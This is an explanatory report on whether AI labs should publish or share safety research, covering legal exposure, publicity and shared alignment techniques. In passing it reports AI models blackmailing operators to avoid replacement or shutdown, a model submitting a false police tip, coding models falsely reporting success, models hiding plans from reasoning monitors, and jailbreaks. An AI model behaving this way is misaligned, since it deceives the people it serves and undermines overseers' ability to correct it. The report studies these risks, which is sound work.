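| A way past the safeguards of several released models | Anyone who can copy the instructions | The companies that run those models | Within weeks | Yes. Warn the companies first, then publish the type of weakness and how often the attack worked |
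| 5,000 examples that teach a coding model to report failure honestly | Few people, though rivals could build better products | Every company with a coding model | Within a year | No. Others need the examples or the recipe |
| A test for whether a model hides its goals | Developers who train a model to pass it | Other labs and outside researchers | Unknown | Mostly. Publish the design and results, add a marker string, and keep some questions private |

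Secrecy is less useful if attackers would soon discover the same thing themselves, because it can't protect against people who already know. But Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers should not justify publishing a dangerous paper by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasoned that way, all of them would publish. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

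The danger of publishing a result can change over time. Once companies have repaired their safeguards, the details of an old attack become less dangerous and more useful to people designing new defences, so a lab that withholds a result should set a date to reconsider. A result that readers could easily misinterpret may need only a short delay while the researchers run more tests. Cryptographic weaknesses may need a much longer delay, because even after everyone has moved to new standards, the methods might still let someone decrypt old messages they had intercepted and stored.

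## How do lawsuits and bad publicity discourage publication?

A frontier lab may withhold a finding because it could help someone sue the company or make the company look bad, even if the finding would help no attacker and few competitors. These worries are greatest when research reveals a fault in a product already on sale.

### How a written finding becomes evidence

Suppose a lab's coding model falsely reports success on 8% of the tasks it cannot finish. A researcher records this in an internal report in March, and the lab releases the model in April without fixing it. In June a customer loses $20 million because the model falsely reported that it had repaired a payment system, and the customer sues.

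The report shows what the lab knew and when. To prove negligence, the customer normally has to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care, which is much easier with a dated description of the fault than with an argument that the lab should have found it. In many American states, a jury can also award extra damages to punish a company that knowingly ignored a danger.

A customer who sues a lab can get an internal safety report through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, including drafts and messages between staff. Attorney-client privilege exempts confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. Courts punish labs that delete such a report once they expect a lawsuit.

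The report may also contradict what the lab's executives have said. If they told customers that the model describes its work accurately, a customer who sues can add a claim of deception. If they told investors that they knew of no serious reliability problem, shareholders may sue too.

The lab's legal exposure doesn't depend on publication, since the customer could demand the report either way. Publishing it would mainly alert people with losses that there was something to look for. It might also help the lab, because a customer who had read the warning would find it hard to claim deception. To avoid the exposure altogether, the lab would have to never run the test or never write down the result. That would be worse for safety than secrecy, because the lab's own engineers might not learn of the fault either.

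### Meta's research on young users

The closest precedent is the litigation over Meta's internal research on how Instagram and Facebook affect young people. Meta surveyed 2,500 teenagers in 2019, and its internal documents included the sentence "Teens are hooked despite how it makes them feel."

In 2020, in a project code-named Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook and Instagram. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. School districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work instead of publishing, and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the result (Horwitz, 2025, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*). They also allege that staff privately assured Nick Clegg,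 then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid, and that one employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed. That could be true, since people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. The reported result was also about users in general, not teenagers. Meta opposed unsealing the documents behind the filing, so outsiders could not check either side's account.

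In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, leaked company documents, including research, to officials and reporters, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. The Mercury research became public through legal discovery five years after the project.

#### What plaintiffs did with it

Investors were the first to sue. In October 2021 Ohio's attorney general brought a case on behalf of a state pension fund that had invested in Meta, and the complaint drew largely on Haugen's documents, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Shake Securities Fraud Suit Over Statements About Content, Teen Safety*. In an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a federal judge dismissed some claims and let others continue. Mondaq's *Northern District of California Pares Claims in Putative Class Action* explained that the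 investors had adequately alleged false or misleading statements, the required state of mind and a resulting loss. Judges generally assume the allegations are true at that stage, so the ruling did not establish that Meta deceived anyone.

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, after an investigation that followed the newspaper reports. Meta tried to end the case before trial, but the judge refused in June 2026, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). When the trial opened in August, California's lawyer quoted the internal research to the jury and said, "They knew." Scottish Legal News' *Meta accused of hiding evidence that Instagram is addictive to teenagers* reported both this and Meta's reply that the states had no proof it had misled anyone in those states.

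Eight days later the states announced a settlement in which Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to 47 states and add safety features for children, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The payment is about 8% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Nobody can say how much of the money was due to the research, because the case ended before a verdict and also included claims that Meta collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

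Individual users have sued too. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, and Meta has appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). The award is small for Meta, but social media companies face thousands of lawsuits (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026), and a single internal study could be useful evidence in many of them.

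Meta's research concerned harm to people already using its products. Much AI safety research concerns invented scenarios or future models, so a plaintiff would struggle to connect it to an injury. The Meta precedent is most relevant to research on practical risks such as self-harm, which is also the kind OpenAI reportedly leaves unpublished most often. Legal exposure could be part of the reason, though no one from OpenAI has said so.

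#### What happened to later research

Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate committee that the company responded to Haugen's leak by tightening control over research. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he said that researchers on sensitive subjects had to get a company lawyer to approve their plans, data and reports at every stage. After one of his studies found that many users of Meta's virtual reality headsets had experienced harassment or other harm, he said, Meta removed questions about emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also said that Meta demanded he erase evidence that adults or others had asked underage users in Germany for sex acts and nude photos.

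Six current and former researchers, including Sattizahn, made such allegations. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reported their claim that lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability". A Meta spokesperson quoted in Serino's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* called the claims "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". In October 2026, Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported that newly unredacted documents showed Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study teenagers' health.

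Stronger evidence comes from four documents that Meta handed over in a lawsuit by the District of Columbia and then tried to take back as privileged. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing related lawsuits. In two of them, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.

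Privilege does not cover advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia found probable cause to apply this exception and ordered Meta to produce the documents. Williams stressed in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that the court had not decided whether Meta committed misconduct. Meta replied that nobody had deleted or destroyed research findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

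Two California courts considered the same four documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege. Employees had sworn that they destroyed nothing, and the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. One of the courts held that privilege covers advice about what to research next, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as the company does not destroy the evidence or conceal it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, supporting Meta, described such advice as routine in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). For example, lawyers warn employees not to present a personal guess as the company's conclusion, or to write "this is negligence" in their notes.

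The District's appeals court refused to overturn Williams's order in July 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026), it held only that the order was not a "clear and indisputable error", so the disagreement with California remains. In June, a federal magistrate judge had refused to give the states lawyer-client communications but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). A federal judge later told Meta to review its privilege claims for 300 documents again, according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

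Most of the large American AI companies are based in California. If California courts keep to this approach, a plaintiff who sues a frontier lab there could obtain an unpublished safety study but not the legal advice against publishing it. The plaintiff might still not learn whether the company withheld the study because it feared lawsuits, competitors or harm to the public.

### The legal risks of silence

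Meta left research unpublished but was still sued. The documents became public anyway, and plaintiffs used the secrecy as evidence of deception. A company that does no research can still lose a negligence case if a jury decides it should have known about the danger. Some laws also require AI companies to disclose certain risks and incidents.

Selling shares to the public creates further pressure to disclose. American securities law lets buyers sue if a company's registration document misleads them by omitting an important fact. In November 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed in an amended registration document that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is part of its safety framework and covers both observed and expected speed-ups. Anthropic based its conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate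 of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

A company worried only about bad publicity might have kept quiet about this. But if Anthropic had said nothing and the threshold later led to costly precautions or a delayed product, shareholders could have accused it of hiding a known risk. Anthropic might have announced the news even without a share sale, so the filing doesn't prove that securities law prompted the disclosure. The filing also gave investors only a conclusion, and outside researchers would need much more to check the measurements.

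### What staff may reveal

Haugen's leak showed that a single employee can make a company's internal research public. Frontier labs use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from revealing company information, which normally includes unpublished research. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong one or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements.

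Former OpenAI researchers still had a duty of confidentiality, so they may have been free to complain that the company resisted a paper but not to describe the paper's results. This could be why Adler and others reported pushback without naming a particular paper.

Whistleblower laws protect only some disclosures. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to government authorities or to people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it. The law does not give them a general right to publish research or send it to an outside safety organisation. Many useful findings would not reveal a danger of that kind. For example, other labs would want to know that a popular alignment technique stops working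 on larger models, but the failure might not yet threaten anyone.

### Bad publicity

Bad publicity can discourage a company from publishing even when nobody has grounds to sue. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had often resorted to blackmail in a test. Claude was working at a fictional company and read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It then threatened to reveal the affair. The BBC's headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", did not mention the test.

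Anthropic first reported blackmail in tests of its own model, Claude. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but news outlets were still writing about Claude's blackmail in 2026. A company that had never run the test would have had no result to attract such coverage.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. Fortune and The Business Times covered the incident, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

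The blackmail headlines were about what a model might do, but the police also objected to how the company had behaved. Their complaint is a reason to disclose sooner rather than to disclose less. However, the tip reached a real police force, so it would probably have drawn stronger criticism than a fictional test even if Anthropic had reported it the next day.

#### Are companies that disclose punished more?

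A company deciding whether to reveal an embarrassing finding weighs a certain cost against an uncertain one. If disclosure would cost it $20 million in lost business and being caught hiding the finding would cost $150 million, hiding is cheaper on average when the chance of being caught is below about 13% (20 / 150). Managers may also care less about a penalty that arrives years later. Mercury took five years to become public, and by then some of the people responsible could have moved to other jobs.

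Meta's $17 billion and Anthropic's bad headlines come from cases too different to show that silence harms a company far more than publishing does. Meta's research concerned harm to real teenagers on a huge scale, while Anthropic's blackmail test harmed nobody. Anthropic grew rapidly after the blackmail story, which makes a mass loss of customers unlikely but does not show how fast it would have grown without the story.

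A better study would collect incidents at many AI companies and record whether the company, a journalist, an outside tester or a court revealed each one. Researchers could match incidents of similar seriousness at companies of similar size, then compare the press coverage, lost customers, lawsuits and official investigations that followed. If incidents that companies revealed themselves drew more criticism than similar ones that others exposed, that would be evidence of a penalty for honesty.

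Such a study would still miss every incident that stayed secret. Those incidents brought the companies no bad publicity, so leaving them out makes silence look more damaging to companies than it is. Documents that emerge in lawsuits years later could help researchers estimate how many incidents they had missed.

An experiment could avoid this problem. Researchers could give business customers the same account of a model's misbehaviour and randomly vary the ending: the company reported it within a week, the company reported it after two months, or a newspaper exposed it. A fourth group would read about the company but not the incident, as if the company had kept it secret. If trust were much lower than in the fourth group even after a prompt report, companies would have good reason to fear disclosure. If it were much lower still after a newspaper exposed the incident, they would also have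 reason to fear being caught.

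## Should competing companies share their alignment techniques?

A company can have good commercial or legal reasons to keep an alignment technique private even when everyone would be better off if its rivals used it too. Some researchers and company leaders therefore want alignment to be a precompetitive commons, a body of knowledge that rivals build and use together while competing on their products.

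### The case for a commons

A company that shares an alignment technique can still use it. For example, a lab that gives away 5,000 examples of honest failure reports can still train its own models on them. The lab may lose customers to the rivals it has helped, which can be reason enough for a single company to refuse, but its models stay as safe as before.

An accident at one company can also hurt the others. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of AI regulation, considers a disaster that leads to a government backlash and an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest.

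Without sharing, each lab repeats the others' work. Suppose five labs each spend $20 million to find the same fix, for a total of $100 million. If one lab found it and the other four spent $3 million each to adapt it, the total would be $32 million. The labs could spend the $68 million saved on other problems. Some repetition is useful, though, because two teams that reach the same answer separately have checked each other's work.

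Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made an early version of the case for sharing in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while all three were at OpenAI. They described safe development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain if everyone cooperated but each expects to do better by not cooperating. As one remedy, they proposed joint safety research, within the limits of competition law. They expected this to produce useful methods and to build trust by letting companies see what their rivals were working on.

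Their reasoning also shows how much trust a company needs. The next table gives invented payoffs to Lab A, which is deciding whether to share its techniques with Lab B.

| | Lab B shares | Lab B does not share |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A shares | 8 | 2 |
| Lab A does not share | 7 | 4 |

Suppose Lab A's payoff is 8 if both labs share their techniques, 7 if only Lab B shares, 4 if neither does, and 2 if only Lab A does. Lab A then does better by sharing if the probability that Lab B will share is above two-thirds. Exchanging techniques in small steps reduces what Lab A loses if Lab B gives nothing back. If this raised the lowest payoff from 2 to 3, the threshold would fall to one-half. But if Lab A could get 9 instead of 7 when only Lab B shares, it would do better to keep its techniques private however likely Lab B was to share. The labs would then need a rule that changes the payoffs, such as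 excluding any company that does not contribute.

Company leaders have since supported cooperation in general terms. In August 2025, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, quoted by OODA Loop, asked how the industry sets "a standard for safety and collaboration" while companies compete for talent and users. That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recommended that frontier labs "share safety research" and what they learn about new risks, and compared this to the development of building codes. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He called for safety standards that developers must meet before they continue.

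Labs could agree on a safety standard without sharing the techniques they use to meet it. For example, they could set a maximum rate of deception while each kept its method private, just as a building code can require a wall to withstand fire for two hours without specifying how to build it. Anthropic, however, has released the software its AI agents use to do alignment research so that, in its words, others could use it to "align their own models".

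### Careless companies can free-ride

Suppose a careless lab spends 10% of its research budget on safety because its customers would leave if its models misbehaved too often. If it can copy a rival's methods for 2%, it can spend the other 8% on making its models more powerful. The lab that did the original research would then have helped its least cautious competitor advance faster.

*On closed-door AI safety research* lists the need for each lab to do its own safety work among the possible benefits of secrecy. A lab that cannot copy other labs' techniques has to pay for its own safety team, which leaves less for capabilities research. It also ends up with staff who understand its methods. A lab that copied a method might not notice when it stopped working on a new model.

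The argument for withholding alignment techniques from a careless lab assumes that the lab would do the research itself without them, but the lab might instead release a less safe model. Withholding a technique forces the lab to spend more on safety if laws or customers enforce a minimum standard. Otherwise, withholding it mostly makes the lab's models more dangerous.

### Some techniques also raise capability

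*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses truthfulness as an example of how safety and capability overlap. Researchers can make a model more truthful by making it more honest, but also by making it more accurate, which makes it more capable in general. Pachocki wrote that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had "generally been very intertwined with general AI progress".

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers report a method's effect on general capabilities alongside its effect on safety. This would help a lab decide which methods to share first. Suppose two methods each halve a model's rate of deception, but one also raises its coding score by 10%. The lab could share the method that doesn't raise the score with less risk of speeding up the AI race.

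In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models how sharing capabilities research would affect a race between three labs. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his example, this takes 18 months, or 69 under a common rule on pace. If every lab published its capabilities findings immediately, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the extra danger its research created.

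Gan warned that real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, are incomplete and reach foreign rivals. Partial sharing could help lagging labs without removing anyone's reason to race. The result therefore gives little support for publishing the occasional technique that raises capability.

### One method can fail everywhere

If every lab uses the same method, a hidden flaw could affect all of their models at once. Suppose five labs use five different methods, and each method has an independent 10% chance of failing badly. The chance that at least one fails is 41%, but the chance that all five fail is only 1 in 100,000. Now suppose all five labs adopt a better method that has a 5% chance of failing, and that any failure affects every lab. The chance of at least one lab's method failing drops to 5%, but the chance of all five labs failing together rises to 5%.

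Labs should all adopt the same alignment method if a single failure would be a catastrophe. But if other labs' models could help contain the damage, a simultaneous failure at every lab is much worse than a failure at one. Pachocki expects people to need aligned AI to defend against rogue agents, and that defence would be unavailable if every lab's models had the same flaw.

However, the labs' methods already have a lot in common. Pachocki described two main approaches to alignment training. In the first, developers reward a model for following written principles, but the model may behave badly in situations that the training did not cover. In the second, they build on good behaviour that the model learned from ordinary text, but later training on very hard goals can teach it to bend its principles. Labs that use the same approaches probably already share some weaknesses, so exchanging details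 would reduce diversity less than the example suggests. It might even increase diversity if a lab used a rival's method alongside its own.

### Safer methods can encourage faster deployment

Suppose each deployment of a new model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and a shared method halves this to 5%. Companies can lose this benefit if they respond by deploying more often, because the chance of at least one accident in n deployments is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which rises with n.

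| Deployments | Risk per deployment | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 5% | 14.3% |

Sharing backfires once deployments rise to more than about 2.05 times their original number. If a method cut the risk from 10% to 1%, it would take more than ten times as many deployments to cancel the benefit. Sharing is therefore most likely to backfire when the improvement is modest.

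The method also has to cause the extra deployments. If companies would have deployed three times anyway, the method lowers the total risk from 27.1% to 14.3%. Demand and computing power probably affect how often companies release models more than the method does. But under some safety frameworks, a company waits to deploy until it has reduced a risk far enough, so a better method could directly allow an earlier release.

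*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, extends the worry with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would improve her grip, so she would climb higher and fall further. Similarly, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually, and more powerful systems do more harm when they fail, a measure that delays the first failure makes that failure worse. This argument depends on failure being certain. A better method can still be worth having if it might prevent the failure altogether or give researchers time to find a method that does.

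### What models of technology races add

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of an AI race. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each company chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. More safety makes a company less likely to win, and a disaster leaves every company with nothing. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a company dislikes a rival's safe victory.

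A simple version with two labs shows how sharing could matter. Suppose both know that one lab leads by 0.3, on a scale where complete safety slows a lab by 1, and that each values a rival's safe victory at 20% of its own. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − 0.3. Overtaking is worth about s − 0.3 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth 0.2s. The follower holds back only if s − 0.3 is at most 0.2s, so the leader can stay ahead only if s is at most 0.375. The chance of disaster is then at least 62.5%.

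Now suppose a new method halves the cost of safety for any lab that has it. The table shows the safest outcome in which neither lab would gain by changing its choice.

| Who has the method | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Follower only | 0.33 | 67% |
| Both labs | 0.75 | 25% |
| Leader only | 1 | 0% |

Sharing the method lowers the risk from 67% to 25% if the follower discovered it, but raises the risk from zero to 25% if the leader did, because the leader could otherwise have been completely safe and still won. The second result supports the worry about helping careless rivals, but it depends on there being a single winner and only that winner's safety mattering. Frontier labs release models alongside one another, so accidents at trailing labs matter too.

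A lab that is behind may also take more risks out of desperation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simulated race in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave the same way, a leader could reduce the danger by helping others keep up. But the participants were individuals, and a company's board might decide differently.

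Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled a race to deploy a risky technology. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racers in that model can learn more by waiting. A shared technique could give them some of that knowledge immediately. If a lab would have waited a year to lower its risk from 10% to 5%, a rival's method that does so today removes that reason to wait.

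Fudenberg and Koh's own model is more favourable to sharing. In it, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading company's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge. Faster safety progress makes it easier for two companies to sustain mutual restraint. But even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can, both companies could still race at full speed. Because the model takes safety progress as given, it cannot show whether companies would do less research if they had to share it.

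Gan's results suggest that better safety research cannot replace an agreement on pace. In his main scenario, three racing labs each spend 5% of their computing power on safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to 25% at every lab lowers this only to 53.6%, while a common rule on pace lowers it to 4.1%. Gan took the 75% from a scenario rather than estimating it. He also assumed diminishing returns, so that four times the safety computing produces knowledge only 1.5 times as fast. Sharing techniques might help more than adding safety computing, since it spreads results without using much more computing power.

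Restraint also depends on trust. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found, in a second model, that two companies with little confidence in each other's rationality always race until disaster strikes. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concluded that companies would need to share information about the state of their AI development and that others would need tools to verify it. A company could publish all its alignment techniques and still conceal how powerful its next model was.

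### Seat belts, microchips and accident reports

Other industries have shared safety knowledge or basic research in different ways.

| Precedent | What companies shared | Who paid | What helped it work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's three-point seat belt, 1959 | A patented design, free to every carmaker | Volvo | The belt worked in any car, and governments later required it |
| Sematech, founded in 1987 by 14 American chipmakers | Manufacturing research, equipment tests and standards | Members and, until 1996, the US government | Members had the same equipment suppliers and feared Japanese competition |
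| The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, since 1976 | Reports of errors and near-accidents | The US government | NASA removes names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for honest mistakes |
| The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded in 1979 | Inspection results, operating experience and good practice | Nuclear plant operators | A government regulator can impose penalties |

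Volvo let other carmakers use its seat belt design for free, which is an attractive precedent for sharing alignment techniques. But carmakers could copy the belt by looking at it, while an alignment technique may need changes for each model and has no equivalent of a crash test. Free access also didn't put belts in every car. Seat belts offer some evidence on whether safety measures encourage recklessness. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars led people to drive more dangerously, which cancelled the benefit. Later studies mostly found that seat belts saved many lives overall.

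Sematech's members were reluctant to reveal their best production methods, so the consortium soon concentrated on improving the equipment they all bought. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that members then spent less on their own research. This could mean that they had stopped repeating each other's work, which was one purpose of the consortium, or simply that they did less research. Frontier labs could also start by working together on tools they all need but don't sell, such as test environments and monitoring tools.

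Aviation and nuclear power mainly share information about failures. INPO's members had a strong reason to cooperate after Three Mile Island, since another accident could have threatened every plant. They also rarely competed for the same customers, unlike frontier labs. Askell and colleagues compared INPO with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, which observers generally consider less successful. They suggested that INPO did better because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could monitor it and punish companies. Labs that want to stop free-riding may need a similar outside authority.

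### What a rival could learn from *Teaching Claude Why*

Publishing an alignment technique can help a rival train its models with much less data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues used 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI advises someone facing a dilemma, and matched the result of about 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI faces the dilemma itself.

They made the conversations in six steps:

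1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Invent a situation in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review and improve the message.
5. Generate a reply, with instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude rewrite the reply with the relevant section in front of it.

Kutasov and colleagues also left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. The rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 2% without step 4, which is within the margin of error, and to 19% without step 6, which rewrites the replies. A rival would therefore know to put its effort into step 6.

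The team also found that documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations helped too, even though the model didn't need to use the tools.

A rival could follow the six steps with its own statement of values and copy several of the instructions word for word from the appendix. It could also avoid a method that failed. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the scoring model from RLHF to choose training examples, but it was a poor judge of such dilemmas, and the results were worse than when they simply kept examples in which the AI behaved well.

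The rival would still lack Claude's base model, Anthropic's training environments and much of the experience of combining these methods with the rest of training. It would also need a model with good enough judgement to rewrite the replies. Kutasov and colleagues warned that details they had not documented might matter, and that other companies' base models might respond differently. OpenAI found that Tice and colleagues' training documents had a smaller effect on its larger model.

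The technique also would not solve every alignment problem. Kutasov and colleagues did not expect it to prevent reward hacking in training environments that encourage cheating, so it might do little for a coding model that falsely reports success. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They applied the methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but had no systematic evidence of how well the methods work on larger models.

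A rival could test the technique on its own model fairly cheaply. It could train two copies that differ only in whether they receive the advice conversations, then compare them in unfamiliar situations before and after further reinforcement learning. Outside researchers can check a related method more easily because Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* studied it using open-weight models, which anyone can download.

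Kutasov and colleagues hoped that other frontier labs would apply techniques similar to theirs. But a careless lab could copy only the part that improves its test results, and report an excellent score for a model that is still unsafe in other situations. For example, after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling a blackmail test, its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training.

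## What do competing companies share now, and does competition law allow it?

Frontier labs warn each other in confidence about attacks on their models and dangerous abilities they discover. In 2025, two of them tested each other's models, and researchers from four of them wrote a paper together. None of these arrangements requires a company to share an alignment technique. Company lawyers are cautious about contact between rivals because competition law restricts it, but the law treats an agreement to slow down much more strictly than an exchange of safety findings.

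### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum writes guidance on testing and safety frameworks. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) also lists more than $10 million for safety research, which the Forum allocated through a partnership with the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme. Some of the money went towards a test of how much models know about practical virology.

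In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to share information in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) or corrupted training data.
- Threats are attempts to steal a model or tamper with it, including details of who is behind them.
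- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

The list does not include alignment methods. A lab whose coding model falsely reports success could tell the other members about the problem under the first category, as a flaw in the model's "intended functionality". The training examples that fixed it would not clearly fit any of the three categories.

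The agreement is voluntary. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", and had used them to make their models safer. The protocols may include methods as well as warnings, but the Forum gave no examples. It also did not say how many items members had shared or which companies had contributed, so a single member could have contributed most of them.

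The Frontier Model Forum has used the shared information to write guidance and build test data for prompts that could come from either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. It planned to offer others in the field some tools that are too sensitive to publish, and to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any start-up. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) called for clearer legal protection to encourage more sharing.

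### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. They published the results on the same day in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that o3, which reasons at length before it answers, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, such as making drugs or planning an attack. Every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its fictional operator to avoid a shutdown. All except o3 also sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

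OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they gave few false answers. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but made more mistakes. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

These comparisons are rough, because each company knew its own models better and had developed its tests while working on them. The exercise was still useful, because a company can miss faults that its own tests were not designed to find. It also made embarrassing results about both companies public, whereas Google DeepMind's reviewers had reportedly blocked the publication of a paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities.

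The companies exchanged access and test results, but not the methods they used to train their models. Neither company had to repeat the exercise. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests, but Anthropic could withdraw that permission too.

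### The joint paper on written reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, had about forty authors, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and researchers from universities, non-profits and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this text and notice, for example, that a coding model plans to edit the tests instead of fixing the program.

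The researchers argued that this opportunity might not last. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide its real plans. Long training that rewards only results could turn the reasoning into shorthand that nobody can read. Future models might also reason in internal numbers instead of words. The paper recommended that developers measure how well others can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the measurements in system cards, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

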